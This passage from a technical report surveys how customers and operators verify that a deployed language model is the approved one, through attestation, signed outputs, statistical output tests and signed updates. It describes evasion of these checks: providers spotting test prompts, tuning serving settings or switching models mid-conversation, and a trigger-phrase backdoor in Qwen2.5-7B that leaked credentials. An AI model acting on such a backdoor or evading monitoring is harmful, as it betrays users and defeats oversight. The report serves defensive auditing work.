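As in the file checks, a legitimate nightly update looks like tampering when the verifier compares it with the day 0 values. The operator must therefore supply a new reference value every night from the signed manifest for that update. Routine patches to the kernel or the GPU driver also change the measurements. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists up-to-date reference values as one of the conditions for trusting attestation evidence.

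If the servers switch to a new model before the verifier has its reference value, the verifier cuts them off. The operator can avoid this by publishing the new value first, accepting both versions while the servers switch over, and then deleting the old value. If nobody deletes the old value, an intruder can start the old model weeks later and pass the check.

With Tinfoil's method, changing the weights changes the start-up settings, so the virtual machine has to restart. Tinfoil packaged a 183 GB model in just over four minutes, and at that speed the 14 GB example would take about 19 seconds. The restart removes changes made only in memory and lets the operator use a simpler server with no function for replacing its model. Li and colleagues' server, for example, refuses to load a second model.

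If the server measures the weights itself, it can keep running and measure only what changed. It hashes the new weights and extends a runtime register before using them:

Rₜ = H(Rₜ₋₁ ‖ dₜ)

Here Rₜ is the register's value after update t, and dₜ is the digest of the new weights. Software can extend the register but not set it to a chosen value, so an intruder cannot erase an earlier entry without restarting the machine. The verifier recomputes Rₜ from a log of all the digests and takes the last one as the current model's digest. This avoids restarting and rechecking the unchanged software, but the server still has to hash all 14 GB. Delta-signing, in which the operator signs only the difference between two checkpoints, doesn't avoid hashing the full model, because the server must show which complete model resulted.

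If a server can replace its model while running, an intruder who finds a flaw in the loading code may be able to install weights without extending the register. The example model restarts every night anyway, so a full measurement at each restart seems the better choice. Re-measuring only the changed part makes more sense for a small adapter that changes every few minutes.

### Composable attestation

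Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, offer a general theory of measuring only what changed. They treat a system as a set of components S = {C₁, …, Cₙ}. A function A turns the set into a proof, and a function V returns 1 if a proof is valid for a set and 0 if it isn't. For a language model, they combine proofs for the environment, hardware, model and software libraries:

A_LLM = A(A_env ∪ A_hw ∪ A_model ∪ A_lib)

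The proofs should have these properties, among others:

- Composability: A(S₁ ∪ S₂) = A(S₁) ⊕ A(S₂), where ⊕ is some method of combining proofs.
- Inclusion: A(S ∪ {C′}) = A(S) ⊕ A({C′}), so adding a component does not require attesting the others again.
- Order independence: A gives the same proof whatever the order of the components.
- Transitivity: if S′ contains S and V(A(S′), S′) = 1, then V(A(S), S) = 1.

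Their main construction is a Merkle tree over the components, but the program sorts the components' hashes before pairing them, so the root doesn't depend on the original order. For four components with sorted hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)).

Sun and Evans report no experiments, and this tree does not have all the properties they claim. Suppose S₁ contains the components with hashes h₁ and h₃, and S₂ those with h₂ and h₄. Their roots are H(h₁ ‖ h₃) and H(h₂ ‖ h₄). Nobody can compute the root of the whole system from these two values, because it requires H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and the separate roots do not reveal h₁ or h₂. Without sorting, a program could join two trees of equal size by hashing their roots together, but then the order would matter. The tree can therefore be order-independent or composable, but not both as the formulas define those properties.

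This has little effect on computing time. A program that keeps the component hashes only has to rehash the changed component, and it can then rebuild a small tree in microseconds. But an ordinary signed manifest also avoids rehashing unchanged components.

The inclusion formula also doesn't suit updates well, because it only adds a component, while an update replaces one. After day 1, the set would contain both the old and the new weights. The operator needs A((S \ {C}) ∪ {C′}), which removes the old component C and adds its replacement C′. Sun and Evans discuss dynamic updates but give no formula for removing a component.

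Order independence suits a list of the parts in use at one moment, but not a sequence of updates. Suppose one edit to the system prompt sets the refund limit to $100 and another sets it to $50. The proof is the same whichever edit comes last, even though the last edit determines the limit. The operator can make the proof depend on order by including a sequence number and the digest of the previous state in each entry, or by using the register formula above.

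The algorithm also hashes only the components' contents, not their names. If an intruder swaps the prompts of a public chatbot and an internal one, the set of hashes and the root stay the same. A manifest reveals the swap because it lists each digest with its path. The transitivity formula is trivially true because A(S) is defined as a valid proof for S, and it does not show that anyone still approves the earlier state.

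### Signing every answer

A customer may want proof that a particular model produced an answer. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that providers sign every output. This draft, mentioned earlier for its records of training data and quantised models, is labelled "Standards Track", but that is only its intended status, since anyone can submit such a draft. The version of 31 March 2026 was set to expire on 2 October 2026.

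The draft describes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantised copy, the deployment and each output. The deployment record links a signing key to a digest of the weights and includes a hardware attestation. For each output, the server signs digests of the request, output and weights, along with the model's name and version, the deployment and key identifiers, the time, a nonce and a sequence number. The customer finds the provider's public key, checks the signature, and rejects outputs that are too old or repeat a nonce.

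A valid signature would prove that someone with the deployment's key signed this output and labelled it with this model. It would not by itself prove that the model produced the output, since an intruder with the key could sign anything. Proving that requires keeping the key inside a confidential machine whose measured software signs only what the model generates. The draft allows for hardware attestation as evidence of this, but none of the nine steps in its procedure for checking the full chain examines it. When a customer checks a single answer, comparing the digest of the weights with approved versions is optional, so a customer who skips it would accept a correctly signed answer from the wrong model.

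The draft also has smaller gaps. Customers have to reconstruct the signed data from the response, but the listed response headers omit the model version and the deployment identifier. Nightly updates would also lengthen the example operator's list of public keys to about 31, if each deployment has its own key and old keys stay published for the recommended 30 days.

Duddu and He have tested a stronger version of the idea. Their confidential machine signs

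σ = Sign(H(prompt, input, model, output), nonce)

where "input" and "model" stand for earlier attestations of each. This includes the system prompt, so an edit like the one to Grok's prompt would change the signed value. Asking the hardware for a new report each time is slow, so the machine creates a signing key in its encrypted memory, has the hardware attest that key once and uses it for later answers. In one of their applications, this cut the cost of the evidence by a factor of about 24.

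### What can defeat the evidence

All these methods depend on the chip maker. Anyone who controls its certificate keys can make a fake machine look genuine, and the verifier has no independent way to find out.

Physical access is a more practical danger. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that confidential computing protects against software attacks and is not designed to withstand someone who can handle the machine. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from current platforms by intercepting traffic to the memory chips, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key can forge attestation reports. A provider that wants to deceive its customers is best placed to do this because it owns the machines. Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with guarded data centres, though the customer must then trust that company's staff.

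When researchers find a flaw in the protection, the chip maker issues a fix and marks older versions as out of date. Verifiers don't always require the fix. Cohere treats an out-of-date status as a warning on Intel machines. Li and colleagues had to accept that status in their experiments because the cloud platform they used was out of date.

Start-up measurements do not detect attacks that exploit flaws in the approved software after it has loaded. If the serving program has a memory error, an intruder who exploits it may be able to alter the weights in memory or use the signing key from inside the protected area, and later reports will still match the reference values.

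## Detecting a changed model from its outputs

Hardware attestation helps a customer only if the provider runs confidential machines and shares the evidence they produce. Most customers reach a model through an ordinary online interface (API), where they can only send requests and study the answers.

A customer has to compare distributions of answers rather than look for identical ones, because a language model normally picks each token at random from a list of probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. But when Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 requests at temperature zero to several providers of two open models, the answers never fully matched those of a local copy.

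### The two-sample question

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that today's API does. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test

The tester collects answers from both models and checks whether the two sets differ more than two batches from the same model would. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the models are the same. The false-alarm rate α is the probability that the test rejects H₀ when it is true, and the power is the probability that the test rejects H₀ when the models differ.

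The reference answers can come from published weights that the tester runs locally, or from the same API at an earlier date. As with digests, each nightly update makes the previous reference answers outdated, so the example operator would have to publish new ones, generated from a verified copy. (Whether an approved update is good enough is a separate question, which calls for tests of quality.)

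### Comparing two batches of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form and measured the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the API, and E is the average over many pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. The researchers got the best results when k counted the positions at which both answers have the same token. Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, two API answers at 22, and a reference answer and an API answer at 18. The MMD is then 20 + 22 − 2 × 18 = 6. If the reference and API answers came from the same model, it would be close to zero.

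To find out whether an MMD of 6 is unusually large, the tester shuffles the answers between the batches many times, recalculating the MMD after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an MMD of 6 or more, the tester rejects H₀ at α = 5%.

This test needs only text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each (250 requests), it had a median power of 77.4% against models with watermarks or less precise weights. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

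In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one model offered by one provider, against the Llama weights that Meta had published. They flagged 11 as different, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints' outputs differed from those of Meta's weights as much as a different model's would. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.

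### Ranking each answer

Sending the same prompt ten times looks unusual, and a dishonest provider could notice it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt only once. The tester runs a local copy of the claimed model and proceeds as follows:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the API, once each.
2. Have the local copy answer each prompt 100 times.
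3. Score every answer by how far down the local copy's list of likely next tokens its tokens stand. The score is the average logarithm of these positions.
4. For each prompt, calculate r, the share of local answers with a lower score than the API's answer, breaking ties at random.

If the API serves the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so r is uniform between 0 and 1. The test sorts the n values of r and measures how far they are from evenly spaced:

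ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. A large ω² means that the API's answers are systematically more or less typical than they should be.

The researchers averaged statistical power over shares of substituted answers from 0% to 100%, at a 5% significance level. For 4-bit copies of three models, this average was 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64, compared with 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 for the MMD test. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies. A hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules was much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

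The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. When the researchers tested Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test rejected it in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in only 19%. The service left out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

This method needs a local copy of the model, so customers can use it only on models with published weights. The provider of a closed model could still run the test on its own service.

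### Comparing token probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities from which the model picked its tokens. These contain far more information than the text does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token of output and base their test on the average log-probability of each candidate token. For a token v and a fixed prompt, the quantity of interest is

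D(v) = average of log Q(v) today − average of log P(v) at the reference date

The test has to use averages because the values vary slightly from one request to the next, even when the model hasn't changed. According to the researchers, it detects a single step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It doesn't require a local copy of the model, so it also works on closed models.

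Providers decide whether to return token probabilities. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that four of 11 services, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, returned none. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens. The probabilities also varied with the GPU type and the version of the serving software, so a tester who compares an API with a local copy has to allow for these differences.

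*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to keep the cost low without token probabilities by analysing only the text of each answer's first token. *DiFR* (2025) assumes more access. If the tester knows the random seed the provider used to pick the tokens, a local copy of the model can repeat the same random choices, and the tester can check individual answers instead of a distribution.

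### Honest differences between providers

Honest providers of the same model may return different answers because they use different GPUs, weight precision, temperatures, penalties for repeated words or default system prompts. Even changing only the GPU can affect the results slightly. When Zhu and colleagues compared the same model on two NVIDIA GPU types, their rank test wrongly flagged the model as changed in 6% to 9% of trials and the MMD test did so in 8% to 14%, although the intended false-alarm rate for both was 5%.

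The null hypothesis therefore has to cover a set C of acceptable configurations, which statisticians call a composite null:

H₀: Q = P_c for at least one configuration c in C

The tester raises an alarm only if the API differs from every configuration in C. In their audit of Llama endpoints, Gao and colleagues accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights and flagged an endpoint only if both comparisons rejected it. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, because one of the two comparisons is with the true configuration and rejects with probability at most α. But each configuration added to C makes a changed model more likely to resemble an accepted one, so the test's power falls.

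The contents of C depend on what the customer approved. A hospital that validated a 16-bit model may not want a test that accepts 4-bit copies.

The tester can ignore wording when testing agents, which act through software tools. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools an agent chooses in prepared situations. Its similarity function is 1 if two answers come from the same situation and contain the same choice, and 0 otherwise.

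### API-TAIL

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), of the company TokenRhythm Technologies, designed the test in *API-TAIL* for a composite null from the start. They reason that legitimate settings shift all of an endpoint's answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out.

The tester sends N ordinary prompts once each and scores the answers with a local copy of the claimed model. At each position t of an answer, the surprisal sₜ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the local copy gives to the token received. The local copy also gives the expected surprisal Hₜ and its variance σₜ². At temperature T, the whole answer gets the score

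z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

A typical answer scores around zero. An answer full of tokens that the claimed model would rarely choose gets a high positive score. The rest of the procedure is short:

1. Try 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keep the one at which the scores of all N answers add up closest to zero. This absorbs most of the shift that honest settings cause.
2. Count the answers that still score above 3.
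3. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold τ.

To set τ, the tester generates honest answers under each configuration in C and finds the count that 95% of honest audits do not exceed. τ is the highest of these counts. In the published tests, τ was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers.

The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. One audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The power depended heavily on the substitute. For Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests, it was:

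| Substitute | Answers | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Long | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | Short | 11% | 42% | 78% |
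| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

In the last row, the test almost never detected a substitute model that it usually detected when another company hosted that model. If both hosts ran the same weights, the difference must come from how they served them. A dishonest provider could deliberately look for serving settings that make a substitute harder to detect.

Mei and colleagues also calibrated the MMD and rank tests on the same set of honest configurations, and neither test then had any power against 10% substitution. They had adapted both tests, and gave the MMD test only two answers per prompt on each side. A separate check with ten answers per prompt, closer to the original design, also found zero power against the two substitutes tested. The older tests' published power therefore seems to depend on knowing the provider's exact settings. However, in all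 these experiments the researchers mixed a substitute's real answers with answers from their own copy of the claimed model. Nobody has yet reported how well API-TAIL works against a provider trying to evade it.

The choice of C affected the results. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of C, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. C also included 4-bit weights, so a customer who never approved a 4-bit copy would have to remove them from C and recalibrate the test.

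### Partial substitution

A provider can save money and avoid attention by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If a share ρ of the requests goes to a substitute with distribution S, the customer sees the mixture

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρS

The MMD as defined above is proportional to the square of ρ. At 5% substitution it is 1/400 of its value under full substitution, and at 20% it is 1/25. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those of an 8-bit copy. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

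A tester needs few requests to reach a substitute model, even if it handles only a small share of the traffic. If each request goes to the substitute with probability ρ, the chance that at least one of n requests does is 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ. For ρ = 5% and n = 59, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. But the tester still has to recognise the substitute's answer among 58 or so others. If a test could recognise one such answer in four, a 95% chance of recognising at least one would take 239 requests. The original model sometimes gives odd answers too, so a single odd answer isn't enough to show that a substitute was used. With 200 requests, about ten answers come from the substitute, and the chance that none do is below 1 in 20,000. API-TAIL still detected the previous release of Qwen in only 9% to 19% of audits when an outside host served it.

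These calculations assume that the provider chooses at random which requests the changed model answers. But the provider may recognise test prompts and answer them with the real model. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of several common kinds of test question and mistook 1% of real requests for tests. Tests that use ordinary prompts are harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method against a provider who knows how it works.

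A provider can also switch models in the middle of a conversation. The customer's program resends the whole history with each request, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%. The switch also made the substitute harder to detect, because a model that continues a conversation tends to imitate the style of the earlier answers. A classifier recognised Claude Haiku standing in for Claude Sonnet 87% of the time in separate conversations, but only 54% of the time after such a switch.

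Long conversations cause false alarms too. When Tian took the reference answers from fresh conversations, the MMD test rejected all nine honest models in 55% to 100% of repetitions. His remedy is to send the same conversation history to the official provider several times and rank the suspect answer among the replies. An honest answer again has a uniform rank u, and the ranks from k turns combine into

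F = −2 Σ log uₜ

which follows a known distribution (chi-squared with 2k degrees of freedom) if the service is honest. With four reference replies at each of four turns, the test detected 81% of substituted sessions and flagged 5.6% of honest ones. The reference replies cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. This works against a reseller, but if the official provider changes the model, the reference changes with it.

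### Testing every day

Suppose a customer runs a test once a day, and the test has a 1% false-alarm rate. If the model never changes and the daily results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 90 days is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%.

Dashboards that check for changes continuously can raise frequent false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined systems in which one language model grades another's answers. A common check, which compares recent results with a baseline after every observation, raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. In streams that did change, some alarms came before the change.

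The simplest correction is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. At 0.011% per day, the total over 90 days stays below 1%, but each test becomes much less sensitive. Alternatively, the customer can repeat a failed test with new answers and act only if the second test also fails. If the tests are independent, this cuts the daily false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the total to about 0.9%. However, a test with a 50% chance of detecting a change then has a 25% chance on any one day.

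Sequential methods keep the evidence from earlier days instead of starting again each morning. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general form: the monitor updates a statistic after each observation and stops at the first time τ when it exceeds a limit b. A higher limit means fewer false alarms and slower detection. To choose b, many methods use a likelihood ratio:

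E_t = ∏ p₁(Yₖ) / p₀(Yₖ)

Here Yₖ is the result on day k, p₀ its probability if nothing has changed, and p₁ its probability after a change. While nothing changes, this product does not tend to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) attributes this guarantee to Ville's inequality. The guarantee holds however often the customer looks and whenever they stop.

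If an unchanged model fails the daily test with probability p₀ = 1% and a changed model fails it half the time, each failure multiplies E by 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each pass multiplies it by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. For a false-alarm probability of 1% over the whole cycle, the limit on E is 100.

After 30 days without a failure, a single product shrinks to about a billionth, so if the model then changed, it would take several failures just to bring the product back to 1. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) solves this by combining products that start at different times. The example customer could start a new product each day and give each a weight of 1/90. After a long period without failures, two failures in a row would bring the weighted sum to about 57, and a third would bring it to about 2,800 and trigger the alarm. A change that the daily test catches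 half the time would then take about six days to detect on average, compared with two days if the customer acted on the first failure.

If the customer doesn't know how often a changed model would fail, they can average over many possible rates. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) does this with a uniform grid of rates between p₀ and 1. Results from different days don't need to be independent, but while the model is unchanged, the probability of a failure given all earlier results must never exceed p₀. The paper also gives an upper limit on how many extra failures an attacker can cause before an alarm. That limit is above zero, so a patient attacker can stay below it.

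Reusing one batch of reference answers can break this condition. If the batch is unusual, the test fails repeatedly, and the sequential method counts each failure as new evidence. Drawing fresh reference answers every day avoids the problem, as long as the tester still has access to the approved model.

In *Who Drifted*, a sequential test of this type raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. It detected 97% of changes in one dataset and between 83% and 100% in the other, depending on the type of change.

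### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

A test can correctly detect that a model's outputs have changed even when nobody has tampered with the model. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

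On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers caused Claude to insert unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, deployed around the same time. This code exposed an error in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, which sometimes excluded the most likely token. The error depended on details such as how many requests the chip was processing together, so the same prompt could work on one run and fail on the next.

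Anthropic deployed all of these changes itself and denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. If its account is complete, hashing the weights would have found nothing wrong. A manifest covering the serving software and routing rules would have shown changes, but with valid approvals. Only the outputs could reveal the problem, and Anthropic's own evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic began deploying its fix for the routing error on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September, about six weeks after the error began.

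An outside tester would have struggled as well. When 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server, a tester needs 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching at least one, while at 16%, 18 are enough. The requests weren't fully independent, because after one went to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A tester who sends everything in one session may therefore see only bad answers or no bad ones, and should start a new session for each request.

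Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The example operator could do the same by sending test requests both through the public route and directly to a server with verified weights. If only the public route fails, the fault is probably in the routing or the other servers.

### Rare triggers

These tests compare answers only to the prompts that the tester sends. If the original and deployed models have the same output distributions for those prompts, the chance of an alarm is the false-alarm rate, however the models differ on other prompts. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase can meet this condition. If one ordinary request in a million contained the phrase, the tester would need about 3 million requests for a 95% chance of including it. An attacker can also choose a phrase that nobody would type by accident.

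Such backdoors are cheap to make. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide one in Qwen2.5-7B, a model about the size of the one in the example. When a coding tool ran the model and the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials.

Installing a backdoor may still leave traces in a model's answers to prompts without the trigger. Gao and colleagues found that training on code shifted a model's continuations of Wikipedia text, and comparing token probabilities detects smaller changes than comparing text. A test that never includes the trigger might therefore catch an attacker who carelessly fine-tunes the whole model. But an attacker can confine the change to small parts of the model, as Fogel and colleagues did when they altered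 about 0.02% of the parameters. In the example model, the nightly update could easily hide the small shifts that remain.

### What behaviour can prove

In a 2026 joint paper on models with published weights, Microsoft and NVIDIA write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," according to Help Net Security. They advise companies to check a model's signature before studying its behaviour, and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

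Even a perfect match of all output probabilities would not identify a model's weights file. If someone swaps two units inside a neural network together with all their connections, the model computes the same function, apart from rounding, but the digest of its weights changes. Researchers who design output tests sometimes seem to claim that the tests can show more than matching outputs. Zhu and colleagues argue that uniform ranks would imply that the API and the reference model are identical, if the scoring function gave every possible answer a different score. They add that such a function is generally infeasible, and their argument is about the probabilities of answers, not weights.

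Microsoft and NVIDIA are right that passing a test cannot show which file is running. But if a service fails because its answers clearly differ from those of every acceptable configuration, it isn't delivering what the customer approved, even if the stored file has a valid signature.

Their advice also assumes that the company has the files, but a customer of a closed model can't check provenance first because the provider keeps the weights. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to such customers is reliable against a determined provider, and they see hardware attestation as the most promising alternative. Until providers offer attestation, output tests are most useful against careless or money-saving changes that affect many answers.

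## Signing each update of a model that keeps learning

The operator signs each nightly update to the example model so that the file checks, hardware checks and output tests have a new reference. How much work this takes depends on how the model learns.

### How deployed models keep learning

| Way of learning | What changes | What the operator can sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Possibly every weight, at fixed times | The complete new model |
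| Online reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that users accept | The weights, sometimes many times a day | Each checkpoint that goes into service |
| Federated updates, in which many devices train on their own data and send back only changes to the weights | The shared weights, after a server averages the changes | The average, with a list of the digests of all contributions |
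| Adapters | A small file beside an unchanged base model | The adapter, together with the digest of its base model |
| Agent memory | Stored notes, while the weights stay the same | Batches of log entries |

In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a programming editor, wrote on its blog that it uses online reinforcement learning to train its code-completion model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The company said it needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. At that pace, a 90-day cycle would produce 1,080 to 1,440 versions of the model.

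Federated learning adds a difficulty because the operator never sees the training data. If one device in a thousand sends a poisoned change, the server's signature on the averaged changes is still valid. The list of contributions lets investigators later trace each change to a device, unless the system hides individual contributions for privacy.

### Three signing modes

Campbell defines three ways to sign the updates of a model that keeps learning. The detailed rule is in a supplement to the preprint of *AI Supply Chain Security* and in the main text of the peer-reviewed journal version.

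In full re-signing, every update goes through the same five stages as a new model:

1. The operator lists the new files and computes their digests.
2. A program verifies any signatures that came with them.
3. The signing service signs the new provenance record.
4. The signing machine produces a hardware attestation of its own state.
5. The deployment system checks the record, signature and attestation before it lets the model run.

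The new provenance record replaces the old one. The operator should therefore archive the old record, or investigators will have no history to consult.

In delta-signing, the training job computes the delta, Δₜ = Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁, where Wₜ is all the weights after update t. It signs the delta together with a reference to the previous signed checkpoint, and adds an entry to the existing provenance record. A verifier that holds the previous checkpoint adds the delta to it to get the new model. Campbell recommends this mode for fine-tuning that changes the weights only within set bounds.

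In batched-checkpoint mode, the operator signs on a schedule, such as hourly, daily or after a set number of training steps. Between signatures, the system records the model's states in an unsigned log. The next signature covers the accumulated result and refers to the previous signed checkpoint.

Three inputs determine the mode:

| Input | Condition | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | Once a day or less | Full re-signing |
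| Update frequency | More than once a day, but less than once a minute | Delta-signing |
| Update frequency | Once a minute or more | Batched checkpoints |
| Criticality | The update is critical to security | Full re-signing at any frequency |
| Size of the weight change | The change exceeds the operator's limit | Full re-signing at any frequency |

Security-critical updates include replacing a library that has a known vulnerability and responding to the suspected theft of a signing key. The size of a weight change is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared differences from the last signed checkpoint. Campbell leaves the limit to each organisation. (Whether a small change in the weights is a safe one is a separate question.)

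Under this rule, the example operator would re-sign the full model every night, and Cursor would sign deltas. But the rule ignores the size of the model, which largely determines how long signing takes. By Campbell's own estimates, hashing a 50 MB model takes 0.1 seconds on an ordinary processor, so an operator could re-sign it in full every minute. A 350 GB model takes almost 12 minutes, so one processor core could not hash it in full every ten minutes. A better rule would compare the interval between updates with the measured time needed to sign and check the whole model.

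A more serious weakness of batched signing is that an intruder can change the model and restore it between signatures, as can happen between scheduled file checks. If the example operator signs only on Sundays, an intruder can swap the weights on Tuesday and restore them on Friday. The unsigned log might record these changes, but the intruder could edit it. Batched signing also conflicts with Campbell's general advice to sign every update separately. He does not say how long a harmful change may remain in place before the next signed checkpoint, or whether a system that uses batched signing can reach his top maturity level.

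An operator can avoid most of this problem by separating training from serving. The model may train every minute, but the servers load only signed checkpoints, for instance once an hour. Users then wait up to an hour longer for new knowledge, but every response they get comes from a signed checkpoint.

### What a delta record contains

For delta-signing, Campbell mentions only the delta and a reference to the earlier checkpoint. A verifier needs more than that. A complete delta record for day 60 of the example would have these fields:

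| Field | Content on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 60 |
| Parent digest | Digest of the complete day 59 model |
| Delta digest | Digest of the file that contains the changes |
| Resulting digest | Digest of the complete day 60 model |
| Data reference | Digest of the list of that night's training data |
| Code reference | Digests of the training program and of the program that applies the delta |
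| Previous record | Digest of the day 59 record |
| Approver | The person who approved the update, or the policy that permits it |
| Signature | Signature over all the fields above |

The parent digest links each model to the one before it, and the digest of the previous record does the same for the records. Without the second link, somebody with the signing key could change the data reference in the record for day 59 and sign the record again without breaking the chain of models.

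A server that holds the day 59 model verifies the update as follows:

1. It checks the signature and confirms that policy allows this signer to sign nightly updates.
2. It checks that the sequence number is one higher than the last number it accepted, and that the digest of the previous record matches.
3. It computes the digest of its own model and compares it with the parent digest.
4. It computes the digest of the delta file and compares it with the delta digest.
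5. It applies the delta to a separate copy of the model.
6. It computes the digest of that copy and compares it with the resulting digest.
7. It puts the copy into service and stores the new sequence number.

If any step fails, the server keeps running the day 59 model and raises an alert. A server that was offline for three days has to process the missing records in order, because each delta applies to only one parent. The operator can limit this work by also publishing a full signed model every week, so that no server has to apply more than six deltas.

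### When the result is not signed or not reproducible

If the record lacks the resulting digest, the server cannot perform step 6. It can confirm that it started with the right model and received the right changes, but not that it combined them correctly. A programming error, a disk fault or a tampered merging program could put the wrong model into service. The next night's check of the parent digest would expose the error, but by then the wrong model would have answered requests for a day. If the records identified each parent only by a version number, the server could not make even that check.

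One open problem Campbell lists is when signing a delta protects a model as well as signing the complete model does. The digest of the resulting model solves much of this problem, because a server that recomputes it checks the complete model, as it would with full re-signing. Signing deltas can therefore reduce storage and network traffic, but the server must still hash the complete model.

Step 6 can also fail when nobody has done anything wrong. Computers store 16-bit numbers with only a few significant digits. Suppose the computer keeps three, and training changes a weight from 1.00 to 0.00123. The exact difference is −0.99877, which the computer stores as −0.999. Adding this to the old weight gives 0.001 instead of 0.00123, so the digest of the whole model no longer matches.

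The order of additions can also change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, because the computer rounds after each addition. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.008, the total rounds to 1.01. Merging an adapter into a base model involves many such sums, and different GPUs may order them differently, so two uncompromised servers can produce models that behave almost identically but have different digests.

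Accepting results that are merely close would give up the protection that digests provide, since a small targeted edit is also close. The training job can instead store the difference between the bits of the two files:

Δₜ = Wₜ ⊕ Wₜ₋₁, so that Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ ⊕ Δₜ

Here ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. It involves no rounding and gives the same result on every machine. Applying the same delta to the new model also restores the old one.

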